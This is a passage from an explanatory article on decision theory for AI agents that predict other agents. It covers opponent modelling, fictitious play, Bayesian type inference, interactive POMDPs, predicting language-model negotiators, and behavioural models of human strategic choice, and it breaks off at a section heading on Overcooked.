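# Decision theory for AI agents that predict and model other agents' behaviour

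## What is the problem of acting on a prediction of another agent?

Decision theory for agents that predict other agents studies choices whose results depend on what another agent does, when the chooser has some forecast of what that agent will do. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a chess program, trading software, a driverless car or a person. Most of the mathematics comes from game theory. Machine learning provides methods for building forecasts and learning how to use them, and philosophers of decision have long argued about what makes such a choice rational.

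Suppose a company uses a software agent to buy office chairs that are worth £900 to it. The seller, also a software agent, opened at £1,000 and has lowered its price by £20 ten times, to £800. If the buyer accepts now, it gains £100. If it holds out, it gains £120 if the seller concedes again and nothing if the seller gives up and sells the chairs elsewhere. Holding out therefore has the higher expected gain only if the chance of another concession is above five in six. The ten concessions so far seem to be good evidence that it is, but each one has also brought the seller nearer to the lowest price it can accept, and the seller may have opened at £1,000 precisely because it expected a buyer that waits.

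Language-model agents are beginning to search, bargain and buy for real users, according to *Parallelism or Concession* (2026). The paper describes a procurement platform that has an estimate of how likely sellers are to accept a given price. The platform must use this estimate to decide how many negotiating agents to launch and what price cap to give them, and its delivery deadline leaves no time for a second attempt. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had buyer and seller agents haggle over real consumer products. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) also assigned emotions to its agents. Sellers facing angry buyers made concessions about three times as steep as sellers facing happy ones, yet angry buyers closed a deal in only 0.39% of negotiations, against 28.91% for happy buyers. An angry buyer could therefore have predicted every concession correctly and still have failed to close a deal.

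### Players, strategies and payoffs

Game theorists call any situation of this kind a game. Each player has a set of actions, and their combined choices determine a payoff for each player, a number representing how much that player values the result. A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of play. "Always accept the first offer below £850" and "toss a coin every round" are both strategies.

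The modelling agent forecasts another player's behaviour and must decide how to act on that forecast. The player it forecasts is its counterpart. The forecast comes from an opponent model, which assigns probabilities to the counterpart's next actions. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) explains that the term "opponent model" stuck because much of the early work concerned competitive games such as chess, but researchers use it for partners as well as rivals.

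The modelling agent's expected payoff is u(s, t) when it plays strategy s and its counterpart plays strategy t. A best response to t is any s that maximises u(s, t), and there may be several. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game of simultaneous moves has at least one Nash equilibrium, though the players may have to randomise.

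A player who knows a game's equilibria may still have to predict what the other player will do. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives the example of a game in which two players each choose A or B, and both receive 10 if they match and nothing otherwise. The game has three equilibria: both players choose A, both choose B, or each tosses a coin, which earns them only 5 on average.

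Games differ in how far the players' interests conflict. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Driving is a standard example, since every driver wants to avoid a crash and to get home first. The chair negotiation is also a mixed-motive game, because buyer and seller both gain from any deal between the seller's lowest price and £900 but disagree about where in that range the price should be.

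Two-player zero-sum games have a property that makes them much easier to reason about. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that there is a number v, the game value, such that

v = max over s of min over t of u(s, t) = min over t of max over s of u(s, t).

The first expression is the highest payoff the modelling agent can guarantee itself against any counterpart, and the second is the lowest payoff to which a counterpart can hold it. Because the two are equal, a player can announce an optimal strategy in advance without losing anything. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines the exploitability of a strategy s as the game value v minus the worst payoff s can receive, so a strategy with zero exploitability earns at least v against any counterpart. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) defines the gain of s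 against a particular model t as u(s, t) minus v, which is how much more than the game value the modelling agent earns by playing to the model.

For a long time, programs for games like chess only played safe, choosing moves against an imagined worst-case opponent that never made mistakes. According to Albrecht and Stone, researchers in the 1980s and 1990s objected that real players have biases and limited time to think, and that a program that accounted for these weaknesses could do better than one that ignored them. Most of the difficulties in the subject arise because a program usually has to leave its safe strategy to exploit a weakness.

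### Two small games

Rock-paper-scissors shows the trade-off in its simplest form. A win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a tie scores 0. The game is zero-sum with a value of 0, and in its only equilibrium both players choose each move a third of the time. Suppose the modelling agent has watched its counterpart and believes that it plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. By that estimate, always playing paper would beat rock in half the rounds and lose to scissors in a quarter, for an average score of 0.25 a round.

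| Modelling agent's strategy | Payoff per round if the model is right | Payoff per round if the counterpart switches to scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 | 1 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Always playing paper is the best response to the model, but it is also as exploitable as a strategy in this game can be, since a counterpart that notices and switches to scissors wins every round. Uniform play has an expected payoff of zero in either case. If the agent thinks there is a probability q that the counterpart has already switched, paper has an expected payoff of 0.25(1 − q) − q, so it beats uniform play only if q is below 0.2.

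The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs, with the modelling agent's listed first, are as follows.

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Modelling agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry gives the usual names for these numbers: the temptation to defect alone (5), the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment for mutual defection (1) and the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (0). Defection yields more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, even though both players would be better off if they both cooperated. *Replicating Axelrod’s Tournament* notes that these payoffs also satisfy the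 condition that mutual cooperation yields more than taking turns exploiting each other, which would average 2.5.

Repetition changes the problem because a strategy can now react to earlier rounds. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a computer tournament for the repeated game, and most of the entrants were experts in game theory (Axelrod, 1980, *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*). A famous rule for this game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat over ten rounds, an agent that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. An agent that always cooperates gets 30. The best possible total is 32, which an agent gets by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, when the other player can no longer retaliate.

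### Agents that learn at the same time

Many modelling agents learn their strategies through reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy (its strategy) towards actions that lead to more total reward. This works most easily when the environment is stationary, meaning that the same action in the same state keeps the same expected reward. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) points out that in a completely chaotic environment, past experience becomes irrelevant and learning is impossible.

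A second learner in the same environment breaks that condition. Suppose one agent learns that paper yields an average reward of 0.25 a round against a counterpart that favours rock. The counterpart is also learning, and it starts to answer paper with scissors. The reward for paper then falls towards −1, although neither the rules nor the first agent's policy has changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy stays the same, which invalidates the convergence guarantees of algorithms designed for a single learner. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) uses an older name for this, the moving target problem. Learners do sometimes converge. Albrecht and colleagues plot two learners in rock-paper-scissors that adapt to each other until both play each action with equal probability.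 But the convergence proofs they review cover only restricted kinds of game, in some cases only those with two players and two actions.

### Accuracy, use and predictability

People who discuss opponent modelling often confuse three questions that have different answers: whether the prediction is accurate, whether the action the agent bases on it is good, and whether the agent is worse off because it is itself predictable.

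A prediction's accuracy is its easiest property to measure. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) collected 43 programs, most of them entries in two rock-paper-scissors competitions from around 2000, and trained a neural network to predict each program's next move from the last twenty rounds. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The network was right every time about a program that always plays rock, and between 48% and 94% of the time about the competition entries. When they trained a network on thirty of the programs and tested it on games among the others, it was right 55.7% of the time, compared with 69.1% on the programs it had trained on, which suggests that some of the patterns it learned carry over to other programs, but not all.

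An agent can't work out what to do from a figure like 55.7% alone. A prediction error matters only if it changes which action looks best, and some large errors don't. If the counterpart plays rock 50% of the time and the model predicts 80%, with the rest split evenly in both cases, paper is still the best reply. A smaller error can do more harm. If the model predicts 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, but the counterpart plays them 30%, 35% and 35% of the time, an agent that trusts the model and always plays paper loses an average of 0.05 a round, while uniform play would break even. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, even a perfect forecast doesn't change the best response, which is to defect whatever the counterpart does.

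In the repeated game, an agent facing tit-for-tat may correctly predict that its counterpart will cooperate in the next round. If it defects to collect the 5, it has acted on a true prediction but made a poor choice, because it also needed to know how the counterpart would respond to the defection. Similarly, the chair buyer may be right that an eleventh concession will come if it waits politely, but it can infer little from this about how the seller would respond to a flat refusal.

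Milec and colleagues treat building a model of another agent and exploiting that model as two separate steps. They warn that a best response is brittle in actual play, because real models are never exact and an agent that fully exploits one can lose heavily to a counterpart that differs from the model.

A predictable agent can make its own successful choices less effective by repeating them, because its opponent learns to counter them. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) isolates this effect in an experiment that starts from recorded matches of rock-paper-scissors between 21 people and a simple bot. The bot counts how often the player follows each of three habits: repeating the last move, changing to the move that would have beaten it (paper after rock), and changing to the move it would have beaten (scissors after rock). It predicts that the player will follow their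 most common habit again and plays the move that would defeat it. From round 101 onward, a selection procedure chose the player's moves instead. Each time the procedure used one of the three habits, the bot's count for that habit rose by one, so the habit's chance of winning the next round could stay level or fall but never rise.

An agent that plays completely at random is hard to exploit, but it gives up the winnings that prediction can bring. Among the competition programs that Lanctot and colleagues tested, the random player was close to unexploitable and about broke even. A program called Greenberg won an average of 288 points per thousand rounds against the whole population, and no other program took more than about 4 points from it. PhasenBott won 232 on average, but one rival could take 112 points from it. The two programs look fairly similar on average earnings alone, so Lanctot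 and colleagues argue for scoring agents on both earnings and exploitability. The losses to rival programs somewhat understate the danger, because learning algorithms trained against each program separately usually found larger weaknesses.

Being predictable can also help an agent. In the game where both players earn 10 for matching, an agent that always plays A makes it easy for its partner to match. Tit-for-tat is very easy to predict, and an agent that predicts it correctly has a reason to cooperate. The chair buyer's patience, by contrast, costs it money because a seller that knows about it can start at a higher price.

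### The candidate policies

Theorists have proposed several policies for an agent in this position. The most direct is to play a best response, the action with the highest expected payoff against the forecast. A hedged response gives up part of that payoff to limit the loss if the forecast is wrong. In regret minimisation, the agent adjusts its play from round to round so that its average payoff ends up close to that of the best fixed action in hindsight. In opponent shaping, the agent chooses actions for their effect on how the counterpart learns. In evidential reasoning, the agent treats its own choice as evidence about what the counterpart will do, for instance when the two run the same software. An agent can also make a commitment, binding itself in advance to a strategy in a way that the counterpart can detect.

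## How does an agent build a model of another agent?

Methods for building an opponent model differ mainly in how much they assume about the counterpart before observing it. Strong assumptions, if correct, let a method make useful predictions after a few moves. A method that assumes little needs many observations, but it can fit almost any counterpart.

### Counting actions

The simplest method is to count the other agent's past actions. In 1951 George W. Brown proposed fictitious play, in which each player treats the frequencies of the other's past actions as the other's strategy and plays a best response to it. If the other agent has chosen action a in n(a) of t rounds, the player predicts a with probability n(a)/t.

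In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) explain that the method assumes the counterpart draws every action from a fixed but unknown distribution, and that the modelling agent starts with a prior belief about that distribution. The usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which has the same effect as adding imaginary observations to the real ones. With one imaginary observation of each of m possible actions, the predicted probability of action a is (n(a) + 1)/(t + m). The chair buyer has seen ten concessions and no refusals, so it would give an eleventh concession a probability of 11/12. It would hold out, because this is above the 5/6 it needs.

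Brown's procedure was also a way of computing equilibria. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that when two fictitious players meet in a zero-sum game, their average play converges to an equilibrium. (Berger, in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that the players in Brown's 1951 paper updated their beliefs in a different order from those in the modern version.) But convergence can be very slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap, the total the players could gain by best-responding to each other's average strategy, shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/2), where t is the number of rounds. A hundred times as many rounds would then make the gap ten times smaller. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a game of ten actions per player in which the gap shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in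 *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then constructed a game for every whole number k from 2 upward in which the rate is t^(−1/k). For k = 6 the game has 44 actions per player, and making the gap ten times smaller takes about a million times as many rounds. For games that are not zero-sum, *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) lists some classes in which theorists have proved convergence, and also mentions proofs of non-convergence.

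Simple counts ignore the order of events, which is a more serious weakness for prediction. A counterpart that cycles through rock, paper and scissors looks exactly like one that plays at random. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, looks like a player that cooperates with some fixed probability, and the best response to such a player is to defect.

The natural fix is to keep separate counts for different situations, such as what the counterpart does after it has just lost with rock. But the number of situations grows quickly. One round of rock-paper-scissors has nine possible outcomes, so a model that looks back three rounds needs 729 distributions, and a match of a thousand rounds provides little more than one observation for each. Albrecht and Stone describe several ways to address this. One method uses the shortest stretch of history that predicts about as well as the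 longest. A poker program by Ganzfried and Sandholm uses an equilibrium strategy as its initial model of the opponent and shifts that model towards the frequencies it observes, so it has a sensible forecast from the first hand. Carmel and Markovitch searched for the smallest finite automaton (a machine with a few internal states and fixed rules for moving between them) that would have produced every action seen so far. Tit-for-tat, for example, needs only two states. But a deterministic automaton can't represent a counterpart that randomises or makes mistakes.

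### Choosing among known types

An agent can learn faster if it doesn't start from nothing. In type-based modelling, it begins with a list of complete strategies, called types, that the counterpart might be using. An expert may have written them, or the agent may have learned them from earlier counterparts. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each type is, given the history H of play so far:

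P(k | H) = P(k) × L(H | k) / [sum over all types j of P(j) × L(H | j)]

P(k) is the prior probability of type k. L(H | k) is the likelihood, which the agent finds by multiplying the probabilities that type k assigned to each action the counterpart took.

Suppose an agent thinks its opponent is equally likely to be the rock-heavy player from the earlier example, which plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each, or a uniform player, which plays each move a third of the time. The agent then sees rock, rock, paper. The rock-heavy type has a likelihood of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0625, and the uniform type has a likelihood of (1/3)³, or about 0.037. Because the priors are equal, the probability that the opponent is the rock-heavy type is now 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.037), or about 0.63.

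| Moves seen | Probability of rock-heavy type | Chance of rock next, from types | Chance of rock next, from raw counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.42 | none |
| Rock | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Rock, rock | 0.69 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Rock, rock, paper | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

The forecast from types moves much less than the forecast from counts, because neither type plays rock more than half the time. The two types are also hard to tell apart. If the counterpart plays rock in 25 of 50 rounds, the probability that it is the rock-heavy type reaches only 0.95.

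To choose an action, the agent calculates the payoff of each action against each type and averages the payoffs, weighted by the types' probabilities. The calculation also covers later rounds, including how the agent's beliefs would change after each possible reply. The value of an action therefore includes the value of what it would reveal about the counterpart's type. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of rounds the agent looks ahead.

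Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2016), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, tested how much the prior matters in 78 small repeated games. The agent's list contained ten types, always including the counterpart's true type. The agent often identified that type within three to five rounds, but the prior often affected average payoffs long afterwards, because different priors led to different opening moves and the counterpart adapted to them. Priors that favoured types from which the agent could earn a lot tended to raise its payoff, although the prior did not affect the counterpart's true type.

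Multiplying probabilities in the likelihood assumes that the counterpart keeps one type throughout. Suppose one type always plays A, another always plays B, and the counterpart switches between them at random. Once it has played both actions, each type has assigned probability zero to an observed action, and the formula divides zero by zero. Albrecht and colleagues show that adding the probabilities instead solves this case but creates errors in others. If the true type always plays A and the alternative tosses a coin between A and B, the probability of the true type settles at two-thirds, however long the agent watches.

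### When the true type is not on the list

Bayes' rule only compares the types on the list with one another. If the counterpart in the example plays scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each, the agent will become almost certain that it faces the uniform player. It will then see no reason to play rock, which would earn it an average of 0.25 a round.

An agent can complete its task even when its list of possible types doesn't include the counterpart's true type. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, the counterpart alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the agent must choose the same side once. The agent considers two types, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Both are wrong, but both correctly predict right in the second round, so the agent finishes by then regardless of how likely it thinks each type is.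 If the agent instead considers only a type that alternates starting with right, it picks the wrong side in every round and never finishes, although it expects to succeed each time.

The general result compares an agent that always knows its counterpart's true type with one that plans using beliefs over its own list of types. The two agents are equally likely to finish the task by any given time if its states can be sorted into groups so that both agents start in the same group, move between groups with the same probabilities, and the same groups count as finished for both. Computer scientists call this relation a probabilistic bisimulation. The listed types therefore don't have to be true, as long as their errors never change how the task unfolds. The result applies to tasks with a payoff of one for success and zero otherwise, so it doesn't guarantee that a buyer with the wrong list of sellers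 will get a good price. Checking the condition also requires knowing the true types, which an agent in the middle of an interaction doesn't.

For that situation, Albrecht and colleagues propose a statistical test. The agent uses its hypothesis to generate sequences of actions, then scores these and the real sequence by how well each fits the hypothesis. It rejects the hypothesis if the real sequence's score is very unusual compared with the generated ones. In simulations with 2, 10 or 20 possible actions, most versions of the test were correct nearly all the time. A version that used only overall action frequencies usually failed to reject wrong hypotheses, because the simulated behaviours all had the same overall frequencies. An agent that has rejected its whole list can switch to a safe strategy or add a type that learns from scratch.

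### Inferring goals

Counts and fixed types help little in a situation the agent has never seen. A model of the counterpart's goals can help there, if the agent also assumes that the counterpart pursues them sensibly. The agent considers several possible goals, works out what a sensible player with each goal would do, and compares these predictions with the behaviour it has seen. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal, as it did for types.

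The chair buyer can reason this way about the seller's lowest acceptable price. Suppose the buyer believes that this price is equally likely to be any multiple of £20 from £720 to £1,000, and that the seller will lower its offer by £20 a round until it reaches that price and then walk away. An offer of £800 rules out every lowest price above £800, which leaves £720, £740, £760, £780 and £800. Four of these five prices allow another concession, so holding out has an expected gain of 0.8 × £120 = £96. Accepting now gains £100, so the buyer should accept. Under the counting model, the chance of another concession was 11/12 and the expected gain from holding out was £110, so the buyer should have held out. The two models lead to opposite decisions from the same ten concessions because they rest on different assumptions about what produced those concessions.

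Researchers have used the same idea for more complicated preferences. Albrecht and Stone describe a program by Carmel and Markovitch for games such as draughts, which models an opponent by how many moves it looks ahead and how it scores a position. For each possible depth, the program adjusts the weights in the scoring rule to fit the opponent's recorded moves as closely as possible, then keeps the depth and weights that fit best. Negotiation programs use the other side's bids to estimate how much it cares about each issue, such as price or delivery date.

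The method fails when the counterpart doesn't pursue its goals in the way the model assumes. People make systematic errors, which the agent has to model separately. A counterpart may also mislead the agent deliberately. For example, a seller that knows how the buyer reasons can stop lowering its price early, so that the lowest price it would accept seems higher than it is. According to Albrecht and Stone, most plan-recognition methods assume that the observed agent is unaware of the observer.

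### Modelling the counterpart's reasoning

An agent needs a recursive model ("I think that you think that I think") of a counterpart that makes its own predictions. The best-known mathematical version is Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP. An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes a single agent that can't see the true state of its environment. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities after every action and observation. In the interactive version, it assigns a probability to each combination of a physical state and a model of the other agent. That model may be a simple rule or may include the other agent's beliefs and preferences.

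After the agent takes action a and observes o, its new belief in the combination (s′, m′) is proportional to

sum over s, m and b of: B(s, m) × P(b | m) × T(s′ | s, a, b) × O(o | s′, a, b) × P(m′ | m, a, b, s′)

B is the old belief and b is an action the other agent might have taken. The second factor is the chance of b under model m, the third is the chance that the two actions led to state s′, and the fourth is the chance of the observation. The last factor accounts for the other agent's learning by covering everything that agent might have observed and how each observation would have changed its beliefs.

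Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. An agent choosing for a single turn should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure. An agent playing alone is 85% sure after one growl and about 97% sure after two from the same side. In the two-player version, the game places the tiger at random again whenever either player opens a door. If the second player opened a door between the two growls, the first growl no longer helps locate the tiger, and the agent is only 85% sure. The agent hears doors creak, but not reliably, so it has to estimate whether the other player was confident enough to open one, which depends on growls that only the other player heard.

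In principle, beliefs about other agents' beliefs could nest forever, so practical versions stop at a fixed level. A level-0 agent treats the other agent as random noise in the environment. A level-1 agent has beliefs about level-0 agents, a level-2 agent has beliefs about agents up to level 1, and so on. If the agent considers M models at each level, a problem at level l requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that means about ten POMDPs at level 1 and a thousand at level 3, and each can be very hard to solve by itself. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduced the work by tracking a random sample of states and models, but the computation required still grows exponentially with the level.

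Reasoning one level deeper doesn't guarantee a better forecast. An agent at any fixed level may mispredict a counterpart that reasons more deeply than the agent's models allow. An agent without a fixed level would have to model the counterpart's model of the agent, which leads to self-reference problems similar to those in Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

### Learned representations

Since the mid-2010s, researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning have increasingly trained neural networks to summarise a counterpart's behaviour as a short list of numbers, called an embedding. The agent's policy takes the embedding as an extra input, so it can act differently towards a cautious counterpart and a reckless one without anyone defining "cautious" or "reckless". *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), which applies this approach to defending computer networks, explains that it is useful because classical methods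 usually need either a known list of opponent types or access to the opponent's record of play, and defenders have neither for an attacker.

*FOE-Dreamer* builds on LIAM, a method from *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). LIAM trains two networks together. An encoder takes in only what the modelling agent has seen and done, and produces an embedding at each step. A decoder tries to reconstruct from the embedding what the counterpart saw and did at that step. The decoder can do this well only if the embedding contains information about the counterpart, so the encoder learns to extract it. After training, the agent discards the decoder and no longer needs the counterpart's data. Other methods use contrastive learning, which trains the encoder to give similar embeddings to stretches of play by the same policy and different embeddings to stretches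 by different policies. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses contrastive learning to separate strategic intent from random variation.

*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises many earlier methods for assuming that an agent can see everything its opponent does during play and that the opponent's actions always reveal its intentions. Learned embeddings also depend on the agents used in training. For example, the rock-paper-scissors network of Lanctot and colleagues was much less accurate on programs it had not trained on.

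### Predicting unfamiliar language-model agents

A software buyer may know nothing about the seller's agent except what it said and did in a few earlier deals. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tests how well a program can predict such a counterpart in two games where agents exchange offers and free-text messages. In the bargaining game, two agents divide a sum of money that may lose value with each round of delay. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller, each with a private valuation of an item, haggle over its price.

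The training data came from a tournament among 13 leading language models of 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models came from six companies, all received the same instructions, and together they made about 197,000 decisions to accept or reject an offer. The test data came from 91 agents that student teams had built for a competition in December 2025. These agents all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite but had different prompts, control logic and fallback rules. The predictor therefore had to apply what it learned from differences between models to agents that differed in the software around the model. The 91 agents were less varied than 91 independent designs would be, since each of the 34 teams could enter revised versions at successive stages.

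The predictor received K complete earlier games by each test agent, with K between 0 and 16. It then predicted whether the agent would accept an offer in a new game, or what the agent would offer next. Shapira and colleagues turned every decision into a table row containing the game state, recent offers, a numerical summary of the messages and a label for the agent. They gave TabPFN up to 3,000 rows from the tournament, plus the rows from the K earlier games. TabPFN is a neural network that makes predictions from example rows without retraining.

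Their main addition was a set of "Observer" features. A small language model with one to two billion parameters receives the public state of the game and the dialogue, along with a prompt for the decision the test agent is about to make. The system adds the model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it would have produced an answer, to the table as extra columns and ignores the answer itself.

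Shapira and colleagues scored the accept-or-reject predictions by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that the predictor gives a higher acceptance score to a randomly chosen accepted offer than to a randomly chosen rejected one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives the results at K = 16, with the best Observer version in each game.

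| Method | AUC, bargaining | AUC, negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash directly | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Table without Observer features | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Table with Observer features | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The Observer features raised AUC by 4.0 percentage points in bargaining and 4.9 in negotiation. Earlier games by the same agent made a larger difference in bargaining, where the best AUC rose from 0.67 with no earlier games to 0.83 with sixteen. The Observer features also reduced the typical error in predicting an agent's next bargaining offer by 14%, from $552 to $473 on a $10,000 split, but did not clearly improve predictions of offers in negotiation. Most of the predictive power came from the plain facts of the game. With one of the small models as Observer, removing the game-state columns lowered AUC in negotiation from 0.83 to 0.62, while removing the Observer columns lowered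 it only to 0.80.

The large model was especially bad at predicting amounts, and even after sixteen games its bargaining forecasts were worse than always guessing the average offer. But the comparison is not entirely fair to direct prompting, because Shapira and colleagues switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning to save money. In a small pilot with five agents per game, reasoning raised the model's bargaining AUC at K = 8 from 0.79 to 0.86, matching the Observer method, but lowered its negotiation AUC at K = 16 from 0.72 to 0.64. The Observer method was ahead in both games at K = 16. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also well behind the best models of late 2026, so the study doesn't show how a current reasoning model would do.

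The study also did not test whether better predictions lead to better deals, because the predictor worked on recorded games and never made an offer. AUC measures only how well a predictor ranks decisions, so it would stay the same if every predicted probability were halved. The chair buyer needs to know whether the chance of another concession is above five in six, and a predictor that ranks offers very well can still get that chance wrong. Even an accurate probability helps only if the agent uses it well, and *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) found with GPT-5.4 that inferring information about an opponent and using it are separate abilities.

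## How should an agent model people?

Some of an agent's counterparts will be people. The agent will predict them poorly if it assumes that they always choose the action with the highest expected payoff, or that they play a Nash equilibrium.

### Where equilibrium goes wrong

In a game that the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 shekels. In equilibrium, players randomise over the requests from 15 to 20, with probabilities that give each an expected payoff of 20 shekels. Arad and Rubinstein's 108 students chose quite differently, as the table shows. The table also includes the forecast of the cognitive hierarchy model, which is explained below.

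| Request | Equilibrium | Cognitive hierarchy (τ = 1.5) | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| 19 | 10% | 36% | 12% |
| 18 | 15% | 45% | 30% |
| 17 | 20% | 4% | 32% |
| 15 or 16 | 50% | 4% | 7% |
| 11 to 14 | 0% | 9% | 13% |

An agent that knew how these students behaved would ask for 17 and earn 23 on average, while one that played the equilibrium strategy against them would earn about 20.3.

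Equilibrium play requires people to have correct beliefs about others and to respond perfectly to those beliefs. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* that experiments have shown people often violate both conditions. Behavioural game theorists have built separate models to relax each condition.

### Noisy choices

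The quantal response model relaxes the first condition. It assumes that people usually choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes, and that, as *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) puts it, errors "become less likely as they become more costly". In the usual version, the probability of action a is

P(a) = exp(λ × u(a)) / [sum over all actions b of exp(λ × u(b))]

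where u(a) is the payoff the person expects from a, and λ measures how precisely they choose. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they approach a best response. Suppose there are two actions, one of which pays 2 more than the other. At λ = 1, the person picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. If the advantage is only 0.5, the probability falls to 0.62. The value of λ depends on the units, so a λ of 1 for payoffs in pounds becomes 0.01 for payoffs in pence.

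In a quantal response equilibrium, every player makes errors of this kind and correctly anticipates everyone else's. This assumption of accurate beliefs is the model's main weakness in an unfamiliar game. The formula also counts each listed action separately, even if two are the same. If the worse action in the example is listed twice under different names, the probability of the better one falls from 0.88 to 0.79, although the player has the same choices as before.

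### Limited reasoning

Level-k models relax the second condition. They use the same levels as the recursive models of the previous section, but to describe people. Level-0 players follow some simple rule, often choosing at random, and players at each higher level best-respond to the level just below. In the shekel game, the best response to a random player is 19, to 19 it is 18, and to 18 it is 17. About three-quarters of the students chose one of these three numbers.

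Level-k models make the odd assumption that each player is certain everyone else reasons exactly one step less. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer and colleagues, a player at level k instead expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ, so the share of people at level j is exp(−τ) × τ^j / j!. *General Social Agents* (2025) used this model as a benchmark for 1,500 variations on the shekel game, with τ = 1.5 because Camerer and colleagues had found that this value often predicts well. With this value, 22% of people are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2.

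In the original shekel game, this more plausible model is badly wrong about how often people ask for 17. A level-3 player in the cognitive hierarchy thinks that many opponents are at level 1 and will ask for 19, so it asks for 18 rather than 17. Both models also depend on a guess about what level-0 players do, and in their basic form neither allows for mistakes by higher-level players.

Models that combine noise with limited reasoning predict people's choices better than models with either alone. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) compared five models on ten sets of experimental data, and a model with both features consistently gave the best predictions of choices it had not been fitted to. Zhu and colleagues ran a much larger test, using 93,460 choices by about 4,900 people in 2,416 games with two actions per player. They measured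 each model's "completeness" on a scale where random guessing scores 0% and a neural network trained on the same data scores 100%. Nash equilibrium scored 24%, while a model that combined level-1 reasoning, quantal noise and risk aversion scored 82%.

Most of the remaining gap closed when Zhu and colleagues let the parameters vary from game to game, which raised the score to 97%. Varying the precision of people's own choices helped most, and this precision was lower in games where the best action was harder to work out. An agent that estimates λ in simple games will therefore expect too much precision in a complicated negotiation. The participants never learned the results of their games, so the models describe how people first approach a new game. They also predict how often a population chooses each action, and a particular person may behave very differently.

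### Cooperating with people in Overcooked

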